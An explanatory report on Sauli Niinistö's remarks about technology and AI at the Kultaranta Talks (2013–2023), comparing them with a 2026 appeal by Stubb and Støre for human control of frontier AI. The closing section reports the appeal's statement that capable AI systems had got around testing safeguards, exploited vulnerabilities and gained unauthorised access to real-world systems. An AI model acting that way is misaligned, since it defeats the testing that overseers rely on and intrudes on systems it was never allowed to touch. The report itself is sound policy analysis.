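# Sauli Niinistö on artificial intelligence at the Kultaranta Talks

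## What were the Kultaranta Talks, and did technology come up before 2023?

The Kultaranta Talks were a forum on foreign and security policy that Sauli Niinistö hosted from 2013 to 2023 as President of Finland. They were named after the president's summer residence in Naantali, on the south-west coast. Niinistö was president from 2012 to 2024 and had earlier been finance minister and Speaker of Parliament. Under the Finnish constitution, the president leads foreign policy together with the government and commands the armed forces, while the prime minister runs domestic policy and most European Union business.

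Technology came up at the Talks several times before 2023. At least two guests spoke about artificial intelligence (AI), the economist Bengt Holmström in 2017 and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in 2018. In his reported remarks from those ten years, Niinistö touched on electronic intelligence gathering, automation, robots and virtual currencies, but did not mention AI by name.

### How the forum worked, and what record it left

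Niinistö proposed the talks when he opened the parliamentary session in February 2013. He argued that the world was changing too fast for Finland to stop discussing foreign policy between official reports on it, as the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland (2014) recounted in *Kultaranta talks to be held again in summer 2014*. He took the model from Sweden, as he told his Swedish guests in *Opening speech by President of the Republic Sauli Niinistö* (Niinistö, 2016). He also recalled the spirit of the Sälen defence conference, a yearly gathering of politicians, officers and researchers at a Swedish mountain resort.

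About a hundred invited guests came each year: politicians, civil servants, researchers, business leaders, journalists and people from various organisations. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) helped to organise the event. The Office's *Kultaranta talks on 16–17 June 2013* (2013) set out a format that changed little until the pandemic. The president spoke on Sunday evening. Monday began with a debate before the whole audience, then the guests split into small working groups, whose leaders reported back at the end. Niinistö hosted the event, gave the opening speech, usually spoke last and sometimes joined in from the floor.

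The Office published some of his speeches in full, along with programmes, guest lists and news summaries, and the public broadcaster Yle carried the main sessions. The summaries condense two days of talk into a page or two, mostly quotations from people on the podium. The working groups are the least documented. The 2013 webcast covered only the opening address and the opening and closing debates. In 2015 Niinistö went round the groups and commented on their discussions, but the Office's *President Niinistö in Kultaranta* gives only one remark from him about them. FIIA (2019) mentioned a working group on great power relations at that year's talks, but the Office's *Program of the Kultaranta Talks 2019* (2019) does not list it.

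Some of what Niinistö said from the floor reached the public through reporters. In 2016 Karin Enström, a former Swedish defence minister, said that Swedes had a hard time understanding why Vladimir Putin was to visit Finland that July. Finland Today (2016) described Niinistö getting up from his seat with a microphone in his hand. He replied, "You're behind the times", according to Radio Canada International's *Swedish ex-minister tells Finland's PM* (2016), whose headline wrongly calls him prime minister. A summary that doesn't mention AI is therefore only weak evidence that Niinistö never mentioned it that year. The full text of a speech is much better evidence, but only of what he said in that speech.

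### 2013 to 2016: cyber attacks and intelligence

The first Talks dealt with Finland's place in the world, its values and its possible partners. In his opening speech Niinistö complained that Finnish debate on defence kept shrinking to "NATO good" versus "NATO bad". He then turned to money. The next world war would be fought "by means of the market economy", he said, and a West deep in debt was no longer the one whose money talked. The Office's *President Niinistö opens Kultaranta talks* reports nothing on technology. (It also puts the event in August instead of June, so it is not a text to lean on for fine detail.)

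Russia had annexed Crimea by the June 2014 talks, where the main panel was titled "The bear is awake, what about Finland?". Niinistö spoke about Russia, NATO and national defence, and called economic problems the greatest security threat, according to the Office's *President Niinistö opened the Kultaranta Talks*. Technology came up in a working group on cyber and information operations, led by the journalist Jarmo Mäkelä. The group thought that there had been cyber attacks but no cyber war. It also thought Finland was well placed, with a virus laboratory, good information security and trust between companies and the state. The Office's *President Niinistö concluded the Kultaranta talks* reports no comment from Niinistö on any of this.

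Niinistö did address technology himself in 2015. The foreign guests that year were Wolfgang Ischinger, a German diplomat, Alexei Kudrin, a former Russian finance minister, and Strobe Talbott, a former US deputy secretary of state. One working group discussed intelligence and terrorism, a subject Niinistö considered neglected in Finland. In his opening speech, he said that intelligence mattered more than before because of international tension and "technological development", and that web intelligence was "here to stay". According to the Office's summary of the speech, *President Niinistö opened the Kultaranta Talks*, he also weighed privacy against what he called the right to live safely. He seems to have leaned towards safety. The only remark that survives from his round of the working groups the next day is "Without peace, there is no respect for privacy". He treated technology as something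 states use against each other and on behalf of their citizens, and asked how far a government should go with it.

Sweden first took part in 2016, when its prime minister, Stefan Löfven, spoke at the opening. Niinistö's speech covered the damage to Europe's security order, the coming British referendum on EU membership and defence cooperation between Finland and Sweden. He also discussed hybrid warfare, hostile action that mixes military force with other means such as sabotage or disinformation. He said it could take forms "that we cannot even guess at" and reach every part of life, which made every citizen part of national defence. The full text of the speech does not mention AI or any other specific technology.

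### 2017 and 2018: two guests bring up AI

The theme for 2017, the centenary of Finnish independence, was "the future". The opening speech, *Opening words by President of the Republic Sauli Niinistö* (2017), discusses European defence from the 1950s onwards and how the EU and NATO should divide the work. It does not mention technology. The guests on the opening panel suited that subject: Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, the Norwegian foreign minister Børge Brende and NATO's deputy secretary general Rose Gottemoeller. The Office's *The theme of the Kultaranta talks* (2017) also announced a Monday discussion on politics in the age of new media influence, with editors and party officials taking part.

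Automation and AI came up on the last afternoon, 12 June, when Niinistö spoke with Holmström, a Finnish professor who had shared the Nobel prize in economics the year before. They discussed whether Finland's success would last. "We lay people are worried about the transformation of work," Niinistö said, citing developments in global production, automation and the arrival of robots. Holmström considered AI inevitable and expected it both to displace jobs and to create them. He thought the aim should be for people to do better work with its help. He saw "a bright future" but thought getting there would be difficult, and he recommended training and education, along with a more flexible labour market and tax reform.

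This is the closest Niinistö comes to discussing AI in the official record before 2023. He raised a worry about employment with Holmström, an economist, and presented it as a layman's worry. Holmström was the one who used the term AI and expressed optimism. The Office's *Conclusion of Kultaranta Talks focused on Finland's success story* (2017) then moves on to Donald Trump and the EU, so it is unknown whether Holmström reassured Niinistö.

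The 2018 talks were about the international order, under the heading "Power and strength or a shared order?". The Office's *Program of Kultaranta talks 2018* (2018) lists three opening panelists: Miroslav Lajčák, president of the UN General Assembly; Carl Bildt, the former Swedish prime minister; and Mari Kiviniemi of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In *Opening remarks of the President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, Niinistö (2018) warned of a world where "strongman personalities outweigh permanent institutions" and where former rule-makers might have to follow rules set by others. These remarks also do not mention technology or AI.

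Guterres gave the closing address on 18 June, and technology was one of his main worries. He said advances would bring "fantastic, positive consequences for humanity" but also eliminate millions of jobs, at a speed nobody had prepared for. He said laws to control AI and genetic technologies would be hard to write, and he singled out autonomous weapons beyond human control as a danger. He wanted the UN to provide a platform where governments, companies and others could work on these problems together, and said Microsoft and Google had shown interest. *World Needs Stronger EU, "Fair Globalization", Says UN Chief*, a news report reposted by the Chinese bank ICBC, adds that he thought traditional forms of regulation did not suit AI and that rigid rules would not be possible.

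Niinistö thanked Guterres and called his thoughts "very wise". He took up Guterres's remark that the world is better than it has ever been, and said people fail to notice this because of a human tendency towards dissatisfaction. He also promised Finland's support for the UN. The Office's *UN Secretary-General Guterres at Kultaranta* quotes no reply on AI. Most of the address dealt with conflict and mistrust between states, so Niinistö's polite praise for it as a whole does not show that he shared Guterres's views on AI.

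### 2019 and 2020

The 2019 Talks, the seventh in the series, took place on 16–17 June. Their theme was "The world at a turning point – where will Europe go, how will Finland cope?", according to the Office's *The future of Europe to be discussed in Kultaranta Talks* (2019). The main guest was the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier. The Office's *The change in Europe was discussed on the first day of Kultaranta* (2019) reports that he and Niinistö discussed what still held Europe together, and that Niinistö, with China in mind, said economic temptations could lead countries to forget the rules-based order. It does not mention technology. The final panel, on whether democracy would persist, touched on technology alongside populism, the economy and young people's political activity, according to the Office's *The future of democracy provoked discussion at the concluding session in Kultaranta*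 (2019). The programme scheduled closing comments by Niinistö straight after that panel.

The pandemic turned the 2020 event into a single evening's broadcast on 24 May, titled "After corona – What kind of Finland? In what kind of a world?". Three working groups had met by video the week before. Risto Siilasmaa, who also chaired the boards of Nokia and the security company F-Secure, chaired the group on the economy. The Office's *Kultaranta Talks prepared with video conferences* lists digitalisation and technology among that group's central topics. In the broadcast, Siilasmaa warned that Europeans relied heavily on the big international cloud services. Esko Aho, a former prime minister, preferred using Europe's technological competitiveness to borrowing more. In the session on society, the psychologist Nelli Hankonen suggested moving more services for vulnerable people online.

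Niinistö appeared at the beginning, and again at the end with Prime Minister Sanna Marin and the Speaker, Matti Vanhanen. His remarks in the Office's summary, *The 2020 Kultaranta Talks focus on life after the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), are about public debt, European unity, fairness and trust. The summary attributes the remarks on technology to the businessmen and none to him.

### The discussion tour of 2021

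In April 2021 Niinistö held three discussions with university students, called the Kultaranta discussion tour, to prepare for that year's Talks. The Office of the President of the Republic of Finland expected the Talks "later this year", and Aalto University expected them in the summer. They probably never took place. In the Office's list of Kultaranta news, the next item after the last student discussion is the announcement, thirteen months later, of the theme for 2022. The list has no cancellation notice either, so the gap only suggests that the 2021 Talks were not held.

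The three discussions share an idea that Niinistö took from Professor Eero Paloheimo, that of human responsibilities, or human obligations. Whereas human rights are for people living now to respect and pass on, human responsibilities are what they owe to those who come after them. Niinistö introduced the idea on 21 April at the University of Lapland, in a discussion of great power politics, and counted geopolitical security among these responsibilities, along with climate change and pandemics. He complained there that states could hardly extend their old arms control treaties, let alone agree on new ones, while "the arms industry is constantly evolving". The Office's *President Niinistö at Kultaranta tour at University of Lapland* (2021) does not specify which weapons he had in mind.

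At LUT University on 26 April, he spoke with nearly 400 students about climate change by video and chat. Someone asked how he saw the world in thirty years. The question left room to discuss technology, but his reported answer was about reasonable economic growth, the climate and biodiversity. According to the Office's *President Niinistö discusses climate change on Kultaranta tour at LUT University* (2021), he called their fate a human responsibility "borne by each of us" and predicted a late but serious awakening.

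The last discussion, at Aalto University on 28 April, had the most relevant title: "Money is increasing and technology is revolutionising: Will the economic order change?" Niinistö's reported remarks, however, were almost entirely about money. He said central banks had created money "out of nothing", and he was uneasy when people told him that there was always more to borrow and no need to pay it back. He had asked many economists how long this could go on and found their answers unconvincing. In his view, mutual trust is a currency's only guarantor, and maintaining a monetary system that later generations can rely on is another human responsibility. He also recalled noticing, fifteen years earlier, that the Chinese central bank held about three trillion euros, enough to buy every share on the stock exchanges of Helsinki, Stockholm, Oslo and Copenhagen. Three phrases irritated him as signs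 of putting things off: "next government", "when the economy recovers" and "the coming decades".

The only comment on technology is that virtual currencies were adding a fascinating twist to the competition between currencies. The Office's *President Niinistö on the Kultaranta discussion tour at Aalto University* (2021) lists "regulation of technology and innovations" among the topics but doesn't report what he or anyone else said about it. Aalto University's *Well moderated! Focus on growth and cryptocurrencies in the discussion* reports that more than fifty students registered and about a dozen got to ask something. Niinistö had requested that nobody pick the questions in advance. Those the article mentions were about growth after the pandemic, cryptocurrencies, Finland's part in building international confidence and how to keep foreign students in the country. None of them concerns AI,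 but the article mentions only a handful of the questions, and the discussion lasted more than an hour. The Office posted a video of it, which would include any answer on regulating technology.

Niinistö applied the idea of human responsibilities to security, the climate and money. In the three summaries he does not apply it to technology, though it would be easy to extend to AI because it is about leaving later generations a world in working order.

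### 2022

When the guests returned to Naantali on 12–13 June 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine and Finland had applied to join NATO. The theme was "Responsible, strong and stable Nordic region", and the main guests were NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. There was no session on technology. The Office's *Programme of the Kultaranta Talks 2022* (2022) lists one panel on the Nordic model and security and another on Finland's changing security policy, with the commander of the Defence Forces, General Timo Kivinen, among the speakers.

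According to the Office's *Opening day themes of Kultaranta Talks included the war in Ukraine* (2022), Niinistö's opening remarks were about support for Ukraine and the war's cost to an already weak Finnish economy. In closing, he spoke about Turkey's objections to Finland joining NATO and said that the alliance would steady the Nordic region. The Office's *President Niinistö in Kultaranta Talks* (2022), which covers those remarks and the second panel, does not mention technology either.

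## What was said about AI at the 2023 Talks, and how was it reported?

Niinistö mentioned artificial intelligence once in his opening speech on 18 June 2023, as an example of a technology that Finland's economy and security increasingly depended on. A panel discussed AI the next afternoon, but the only account found is three sentences long and does not attribute any view to a particular speaker. Searches found no news reports on the 2023 Talks, although there were probably many.

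### Niinistö's last Talks as host

The Talks took place on 18–19 June at the Presidential Palace in Helsinki, because the house and park in Naantali were closed for renovation until 2024, according to the Office's *Kultaranta Talks 2023* (2023). All the guests were Finns, as at the first Talks ten years earlier. Finland had joined NATO in April. The title of the Talks was "Tougher competition, deeper divisions – How will Finland respond to new global challenges?".

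One of Monday's three panels was on technology competition, which had not been on the 2022 programme. The Office had announced the panel on 17 May, a month before the speech, so when Niinistö brought up technology on Sunday evening, he was partly introducing an item on the next day's programme.

### The passage on technology

The passage on AI in *President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö's opening speech* (Niinistö, 2023) is seven sentences long and comes about halfway through. Niinistö had just said that a crisis between China and the United States would be disastrous for the whole world. He then said that great power competition was "also heating up in the field of technology". The word "also" links the passage to his previous point, so he introduces AI as one more thing over which states compete.

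He then said that Finland's competitiveness and national security were becoming "more and more tightly entangled" with revolutionary technologies, "such as artificial intelligence and biotechnologies". This is the only sentence in the speech that names AI. He gave no example, so he may have meant weapons, cyber attacks, dependence on foreign suppliers or something else. He did not mention jobs, which had been his worry about robots and automation in 2017.

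One of the two things Niinistö asked his guests to notice was that technological development was accelerating. He gave no figures and did not say whether he welcomed or feared the speed. He did not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, or any other AI system. He went on to call for closer work with technology companies, rather than for regulation or a slowdown.

The other was that "in this sector as well, the world seems to be dividing into blocs". He did not name the blocs, but he had just mentioned China and the United States and fairly clearly had them in mind. Earlier in the speech he had argued that Finland must talk with those who see the world differently, and "perhaps in particular" with them. He did not apply this to technology, and nowhere in the speech did he propose talks with China about AI or anything like the UN platform that Guterres had wanted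 in 2018.

As an example, Niinistö said that on a visit to the US West Coast in March he had once again seen how Americans were "boosting cooperation between technology companies and the public sector". The trip included a discussion at Stanford University on 7 March, which he attended with a business delegation. According to The Stanford Daily's *President Niinistö of Finland visits Stanford, calls for trans-atlantic security cooperation* (2023), the discussion covered Finland's NATO bid, its relations with Russia, and tensions among the United States, China and Russia. In the Kultaranta speech, he did not name the companies or projects that had impressed him.

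Niinistö said, "We should also increase such collaboration." This is the passage's only recommendation, and it is vague enough to mean joint research, defence contracts or sharing information about cyber attacks. He added that "enhancing security is our joint objective", where "joint" probably refers to companies and the state but could also refer to Finland and the United States. A working group at the 2014 Talks had already counted trust between companies and the state among Finland's strengths in cyber security.

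The recommendation is slightly at odds with the remark about blocs, since it takes one of the blocs as its model. He may well have seen no conflict. Finland had just entered a military alliance with the United States, and later in the same speech he described the defence cooperation agreement the two countries were negotiating as an important piece of Finland's "security network".

### How much of the speech was about technology

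The English text of the speech is about 1,780 words long, and 118 of those words, or roughly 7 per cent, are about technology. About 620 words are about NATO and defence, and about 480 are about the world order. The passage on Ukraine is only about 145 words long, but the war also comes up in most of the rest of the speech.

The longer passages are also much more detailed. Niinistö said of the world order that 19 countries were interested in joining BRICS, a group built around Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and that only about a quarter of the world's people lived in Western democracies. He asked what would happen if, in a few decades, the West were "being shown the way" instead of showing it to others. He divided the countries "sitting on the fence" over the war into those whose feet dangled on the Ukrainian side and those whose feet were on the Russian side.

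He quoted what he had said about NATO in 2012, when he saw no reason for Finland to join, and explained what had changed. He joked about the competition over who had taken Finland into the alliance and gave the credit to the Finnish people. He also said Finland's main contribution should be to keep its own border secure. The technology passage has no figures and no comparable argument, only the trip to the West Coast. It reads as a list of developments to watch, and is weak evidence that he had a settled view of AI.

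### The first comment from the floor

Prime Minister Sanna Marin, who made the first comment on the speech, brought up technology again that evening. She spoke of concern about Finland's technological capabilities and competence, and of the need to discuss them. She said the pandemic had exposed dependencies, raising the question of whether the country was well enough prepared in technology. The Office's *Kultaranta Talks 2023 started with focus on the geopolitical situation, superpower competition* (2023) does not mention AI in its account of her comment.

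That account doesn't include Niinistö's answer to her, if he gave one, but it does include his answers to two other guests. Iikka Korhonen of the Bank of Finland asked how the West could win over undecided countries, and Niinistö recommended treating them as equals and trying to understand why they think differently. When the finance minister, Annika Saarikko, called for closer Nordic cooperation, he described the informal meetings that Nordic ministers already held.

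### The panel on technology and security

The panel was the last of the three on Monday. It began at two o'clock, and FIIA's *Kultaranta Talks 2023 begin on Sunday* (2023) put Niinistö's closing remarks at half past three, so it had ninety minutes at most. There were four panellists:

- Mikko Hyppönen, chief research officer at the cybersecurity company WithSecure
- Tuuli Koivu, chief economist at the bank Nordea
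- Saana Nilsson, head of cabinet at the Finnish Security and Intelligence Service
- Valtteri Vuorisalo, professor of practice at the University of Tampere

The moderator, Isak Rautio, was a journalist and podcaster, according to a caption in the Office's *Kultaranta Talks in Helsinki on 18–19 June 2023* (2023).

According to the Office's summary of the day, the participants especially highlighted AI's rapid development as something "that shapes societies and international politics". They also strongly emphasised China's unpredictability in technology competition, which could mean that either Chinese technical progress or the Chinese government's behaviour was hard to foresee. The panellists praised Finnish expertise in quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can. They wanted Finland to invest more in research and development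 to avoid falling behind.

The Office's summary lists the speakers on the technology panel but doesn't attribute any remark to a named speaker. It therefore gives no basis for crediting the points about AI to Hyppönen or those about China to Nilsson, from the intelligence service. For the NATO panel, the Office does single out a comment by Piritta Asunmaa of the foreign ministry. Some of the remarks on AI may have come from guests in the audience, because the summary uses "participants" in the sentence on AI but "panellists" in the sentence on quantum computers and research money.

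None of these views can be attributed to Niinistö. The Office reports no comment from him during the panel, and his reported closing remarks do not mention AI. He may have spoken from the floor, as he sometimes had in earlier years, but only a recording could show whether he did.

Even so, the panel and the speech both dealt with the speed of AI development and with rivalry between states. The panel's reference to AI shaping societies goes further than anything in the speech, but the summary leaves out which effects the speakers meant. Niinistö wanted companies and the state to work together more closely, the panellists wanted more money for research, and Marin had worried about dependence on others. All of these concern Finland's ability to keep up with other countries. The panel may have discussed how to limit or regulate AI during those ninety minutes, but the three-sentence summary includes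 nothing about it.

### News coverage

Searches naming Yle and the commercial broadcaster MTV, and general searches in Finnish, Swedish and English, found no news reports on the 2023 Talks. No search named the daily *Helsingin Sanomat*, the news agency STT, the tabloid *Ilta-Sanomat*, the regional paper *Turun Sanomat* or any Swedish-language newspaper, so we don't know what these outlets led with or whether any of them reported the sentence on AI.

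Reports of the Talks very likely exist. The event was to be broadcast live on Yle TV1 and its streaming service, Yle Areena, according to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. Journalists moderated all three panels, and the guest list included people from the media. Niinistö also met reporters before the Talks began, according to another caption in the Office's photo gallery. No transcript of that meeting turned up. He could have made remarks about AI there that don't appear in the speech or the summaries.

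The Office's own coverage is the nearest thing to a news report. Its article on the opening day leads with Finland's stronger security position, then covers NATO, Ukraine, the declining appeal of Western democracy, BRICS, and relations between China and the United States. It leaves out the technology passage, where the president mentioned AI, though that passage directly follows the lines on China that the article quotes. His staff apparently did not consider the passage one of the main points of the speech.

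The Office's summaries from earlier years could have left out a sentence or two on AI in the same way.

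## Did Niinistö warn that humans could lose control of AI?

The sources found for this report include no warning from Niinistö that people could lose control of AI, either at the Kultaranta Talks or elsewhere. He spoke several times about the risks of new technologies, most directly at the United Nations in September 2023, but did not name AI on those occasions. In September 2026, his successor as president, Alexander Stubb, explicitly called for AI to be kept under human control.

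### Competition, misuse and loss of control

Some people worry about AI because states are racing to develop it, and a country that falls behind becomes weaker or more dependent on others. Others worry that people will misuse AI, for example to spread disinformation or break into computer networks. In both cases the AI system does roughly what its users want. A third worry is loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

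These worries can also lead to opposite policies. A government that fears falling behind usually wants faster development, while one that fears losing control may want to slow down, or at least to test systems before companies release them.

In his opening speech of June 2023, Niinistö talked about AI in terms of competition. The phrase "national security" could also cover misuse, but he did not spell that out. He said that technological development was accelerating, but he did not go on to warn about control by saying that it was moving too fast for people to manage.

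Niinistö came a little closer to the subject of misuse at earlier Talks, when he spoke about web intelligence in 2015 and hybrid warfare in 2016, but these remarks were not about AI. Guterres came closest of the Kultaranta speakers to discussing loss of control when he spoke about autonomous weapons in 2018, and Niinistö's reported reply did not address that remark.

### Where a warning could still turn up

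The record is incomplete mostly where Niinistö spoke without a script. No report turned up that quotes him at his meeting with the media before the 2023 Talks. His replies from the floor, as reported in the Office of the President of Finland's *Kultaranta Talks 2023 started with focus on the geopolitical situation* (2023), are not about AI, and his closing remarks are available only as a summary with a few quotations.

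The video of the 2021 discussion at Aalto University could also contain something that the written summary leaves out. Searches found no Finnish news report with a warning about AI from any year, but they covered few Finnish outlets.

An outright warning from a head of state that humans could lose control of AI would have been news, particularly in 2023, so Niinistö is unlikely to have given a prominent one that went unreported. A passing comment could have gone unreported, since the Office's article on the day omitted even the AI passage of his opening speech.

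### The closing remarks of 2023

One passage could be mistaken for a warning about AI if quoted alone. Niinistö closed the Talks on 19 June 2023, soon after the panel on technology, where participants had stressed how fast AI was developing. According to the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, he wondered at how much the world entrusts to "such an incredibly small group of people". A reader today might take that group to be the heads of the few companies that build the most advanced AI.

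But Niinistö had just made clear whom he had in mind. "Today, we heard the names Xi, Putin and Trump mentioned quite many times", he said. He added that there were "some other hands involved as well", without saying whose. Coming after the names of three political leaders, this most naturally refers to other political leaders. He also said that the thought "always" struck him, so he had probably had it before the panel. It fits his complaint at the 2018 Talks that unilateral power was drowning out multilateral agreements.

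Niinistö's worry was also different from loss of control over AI, which would leave people with too little control. He thought that a few people had too much control over the world. A powerful AI system could make a small group of rulers even more powerful, which would connect the two worries. But that would be a concern about misuse, and he didn't make that connection in his reported remarks.

The rest of Niinistö's reported closing remarks are about NATO and understanding other people. He distinguished between showing understanding for someone and comprehending what that person is thinking, and considered the second extremely important. He also said that NATO membership had made Finland safer but no bigger.

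### What he said about technology elsewhere

Four months after his discussions with students in 2021, Niinistö extended the idea of human responsibilities to technology. In his 24 August speech to Finland's ambassadors, *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö* (Niinistö, 2021), he listed war and peace, climate change, biodiversity loss, pandemics and "the challenges of new technologies" as questions that countries could only answer together. He saw them all as part of the question of what kind of world people leave to the next generations.

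To do this, he proposed reviving the "spirit of Helsinki", meaning the willingness of rival powers to meet at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose final act dates from 1975. He said this could lead to a summit of heads of state from different continents. The world was dividing into blocs, he said, but it had to be possible to talk across them. The technology passage of his 2023 speech includes the remark about blocs but not the proposal.

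Later in the ambassadors' speech he said that new technologies made "all kinds of good things" possible, but that problems and threats were "also starting to emerge". He did not say which threats. The surrounding sentences are about technology changing economies, societies and livelihoods, so he may have meant something like the worry about work he had raised with Holmström in 2017.

He then turned to competition, calling technology "both a platform for the competition and one of its main motives". The great powers were racing to establish their own technologies and standards, he said, which put a small, open economy like Finland's in a difficult position. He warned that Europe would lose more influence if it failed to keep up, and he wanted the ambassadors to help people see the connection between technology and foreign policy. Unlike the Kultaranta passage, the speech treats technology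 as a shared problem for humanity, but it never names AI.

Niinistö did name AI in a speech to the Washington State legislature on 6 March 2023, three months before his last Talks. In *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, Niinistö (2023) said that competitiveness and national security would be closely tied to emerging technologies. He used nearly the same sentence at Kultaranta in June. He named 6G, quantum computing and artificial intelligence as fields where Finland and the Americans had much to gain from cooperation. He said they had to work together to make sure that these technologies would be "developed and used in line with our own values".

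The June speech doesn't make that last point. Niinistö implied in it that others might develop or use AI in ways that Finns and Americans would object to, which is a worry about competition and perhaps misuse. He also assumed that people will be able to decide how AI develops, as long as the right countries work together. In *Pasi Hellmann*, a keynote at a European meeting on internet governance, Hellmann (2023) paraphrased the president as linking AI, values and cooperation. The wording is close enough to the Washington speech that it probably isn't evidence of a separate statement.

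On the same trip, Niinistö visited the headquarters of Microsoft and Amazon, and at Stanford he said that the private and public sectors had converging interests in security, according to the Office of the President of Finland's *President Niinistö in the United States* (2023). He considered it crucial for them to work together as the technology competition accelerated, and he later made the same recommendation at the Kultaranta Talks.

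Two of Niinistö's speeches from around the time of the 2023 Talks indicate what he considered dangerous. At a dinner for foreign diplomats on 11 May, his list of the world's "tragedies and threats" included wars, climate change, biodiversity loss, extreme poverty, the cost of living, and food and energy crises, but not technology (*Republikens president Sauli Niinistös tal vid middagen för den diplomatiska kåren*, Niinistö, 2023). On 22 August, he told Finland's ambassadors that cyber and hybrid operations had become commonplace (*Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, Niinistö, 2023). It was the climate he was discussing when he spoke in that speech of irreversible tipping points and of ordeals to come if people could not bring the problem "under control".

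Niinistö's strongest words on technology came at the UN General Assembly on 20 September 2023. "Emerging technologies are further complicating the picture. The risks are mounting," said Niinistö (2023) in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, and he called on states to tackle these issues together. These remarks don't mention AI or a loss of human control. He had just been talking about the collapse of arms control treaties, so he probably meant military technology, which could well include weapons that use AI. Some of the risks he mentioned may have come from the collapse of the treaties themselves. Elsewhere in the speech he said that countries should harness the opportunities of new technologies together, and he called climate change and biodiversity loss "existential questions".

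Three weeks later, on 10 October, he helped to launch a 20-qubit quantum computer in Espoo. In *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, Niinistö (2023) said that quantum technology would bring "both opportunities and threats" and that Finland and its partners had to manage the threats. He described a race for superiority between the United States and China that affected everyone, but he did not mention AI.

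On 12 December 2018 Niinistö gave an online speech to a Harvard conference on the theme "AI solutions solve disinformation", according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Highlights from The Global Cybersecurity Day 2018* (2018). The conference was connected with the Boston Global Forum, an American organisation that promotes its own programmes on AI and government. He also received a prize there, which the Forum's *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2018* (2018) describes. The organisers presented disinformation as the threat and AI as a defence against it. No text of his speech turned up, so it is unclear whether he warned that humans could lose control of AI.

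The other was a meeting in Helsinki in June 2025, after he had left office, about a film the forum was planning. The Boston Global Forum's *Finland with Every Citizen an Innovator* (2025) reports that he praised Finnish schools and cooperation between the public and private sectors. It mentions no warning about AI, though an article promoting a film about him is an unlikely place for one. His New Year's speeches, earlier UN speeches, interviews and other work since 2024 are more likely sources, but no explicit warning has turned up in them.

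### The appeal by Stubb and Støre in 2026

On 21 September 2026 Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal about the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) says that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The signatories pointed out that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. People had tried to prevent AI systems from doing these things, so the appeal is about loss of control in a way that none of Niinistö's remarks are.

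It makes three main requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
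- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain thresholds of capability.

The appeal had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries when it was published, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). The numbers differ because Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo both signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The other signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Neither the United States nor China signed, which is a serious weakness because much of the competition was between those two, as Niinistö had said. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier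 AI control call*.

Guterres, still UN Secretary-General, welcomed the appeal, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The proposed institution resembles the UN platform Guterres had asked for at Kultaranta eight years earlier, though with firmer tasks. In November the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. The Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, but she was speaking for one of the governments behind the appeal.

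The appeal and the 2023 speech differ most on how to deal with companies and rival states. Niinistö wanted the state to cooperate more with technology companies, while Stubb and Støre want companies to submit to mandatory tests and outside evaluation. Niinistö described a world dividing into blocs and wanted Finland to follow the American example. In the Office of the President of Finland's announcement, Stubb said that people could respond to AI by competing, cooperating or withdrawing, and that cooperating was the right choice. Støre said there that the development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control of it. Niinistö had noted the pace without objecting to it. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because he spoke three years earlier, before the incidents that the appeal cites.

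No source found indicates that Niinistö inspired or took part in the appeal, and he did not sign it. Both men behind it had been guests at his Talks, Støre in 2022 and Stubb, then a professor at the European University Institute, in 2023. Stubb gave a commentary speech on the second day, but the only view the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland attributes to him is that the global south would play a much larger role in the future.
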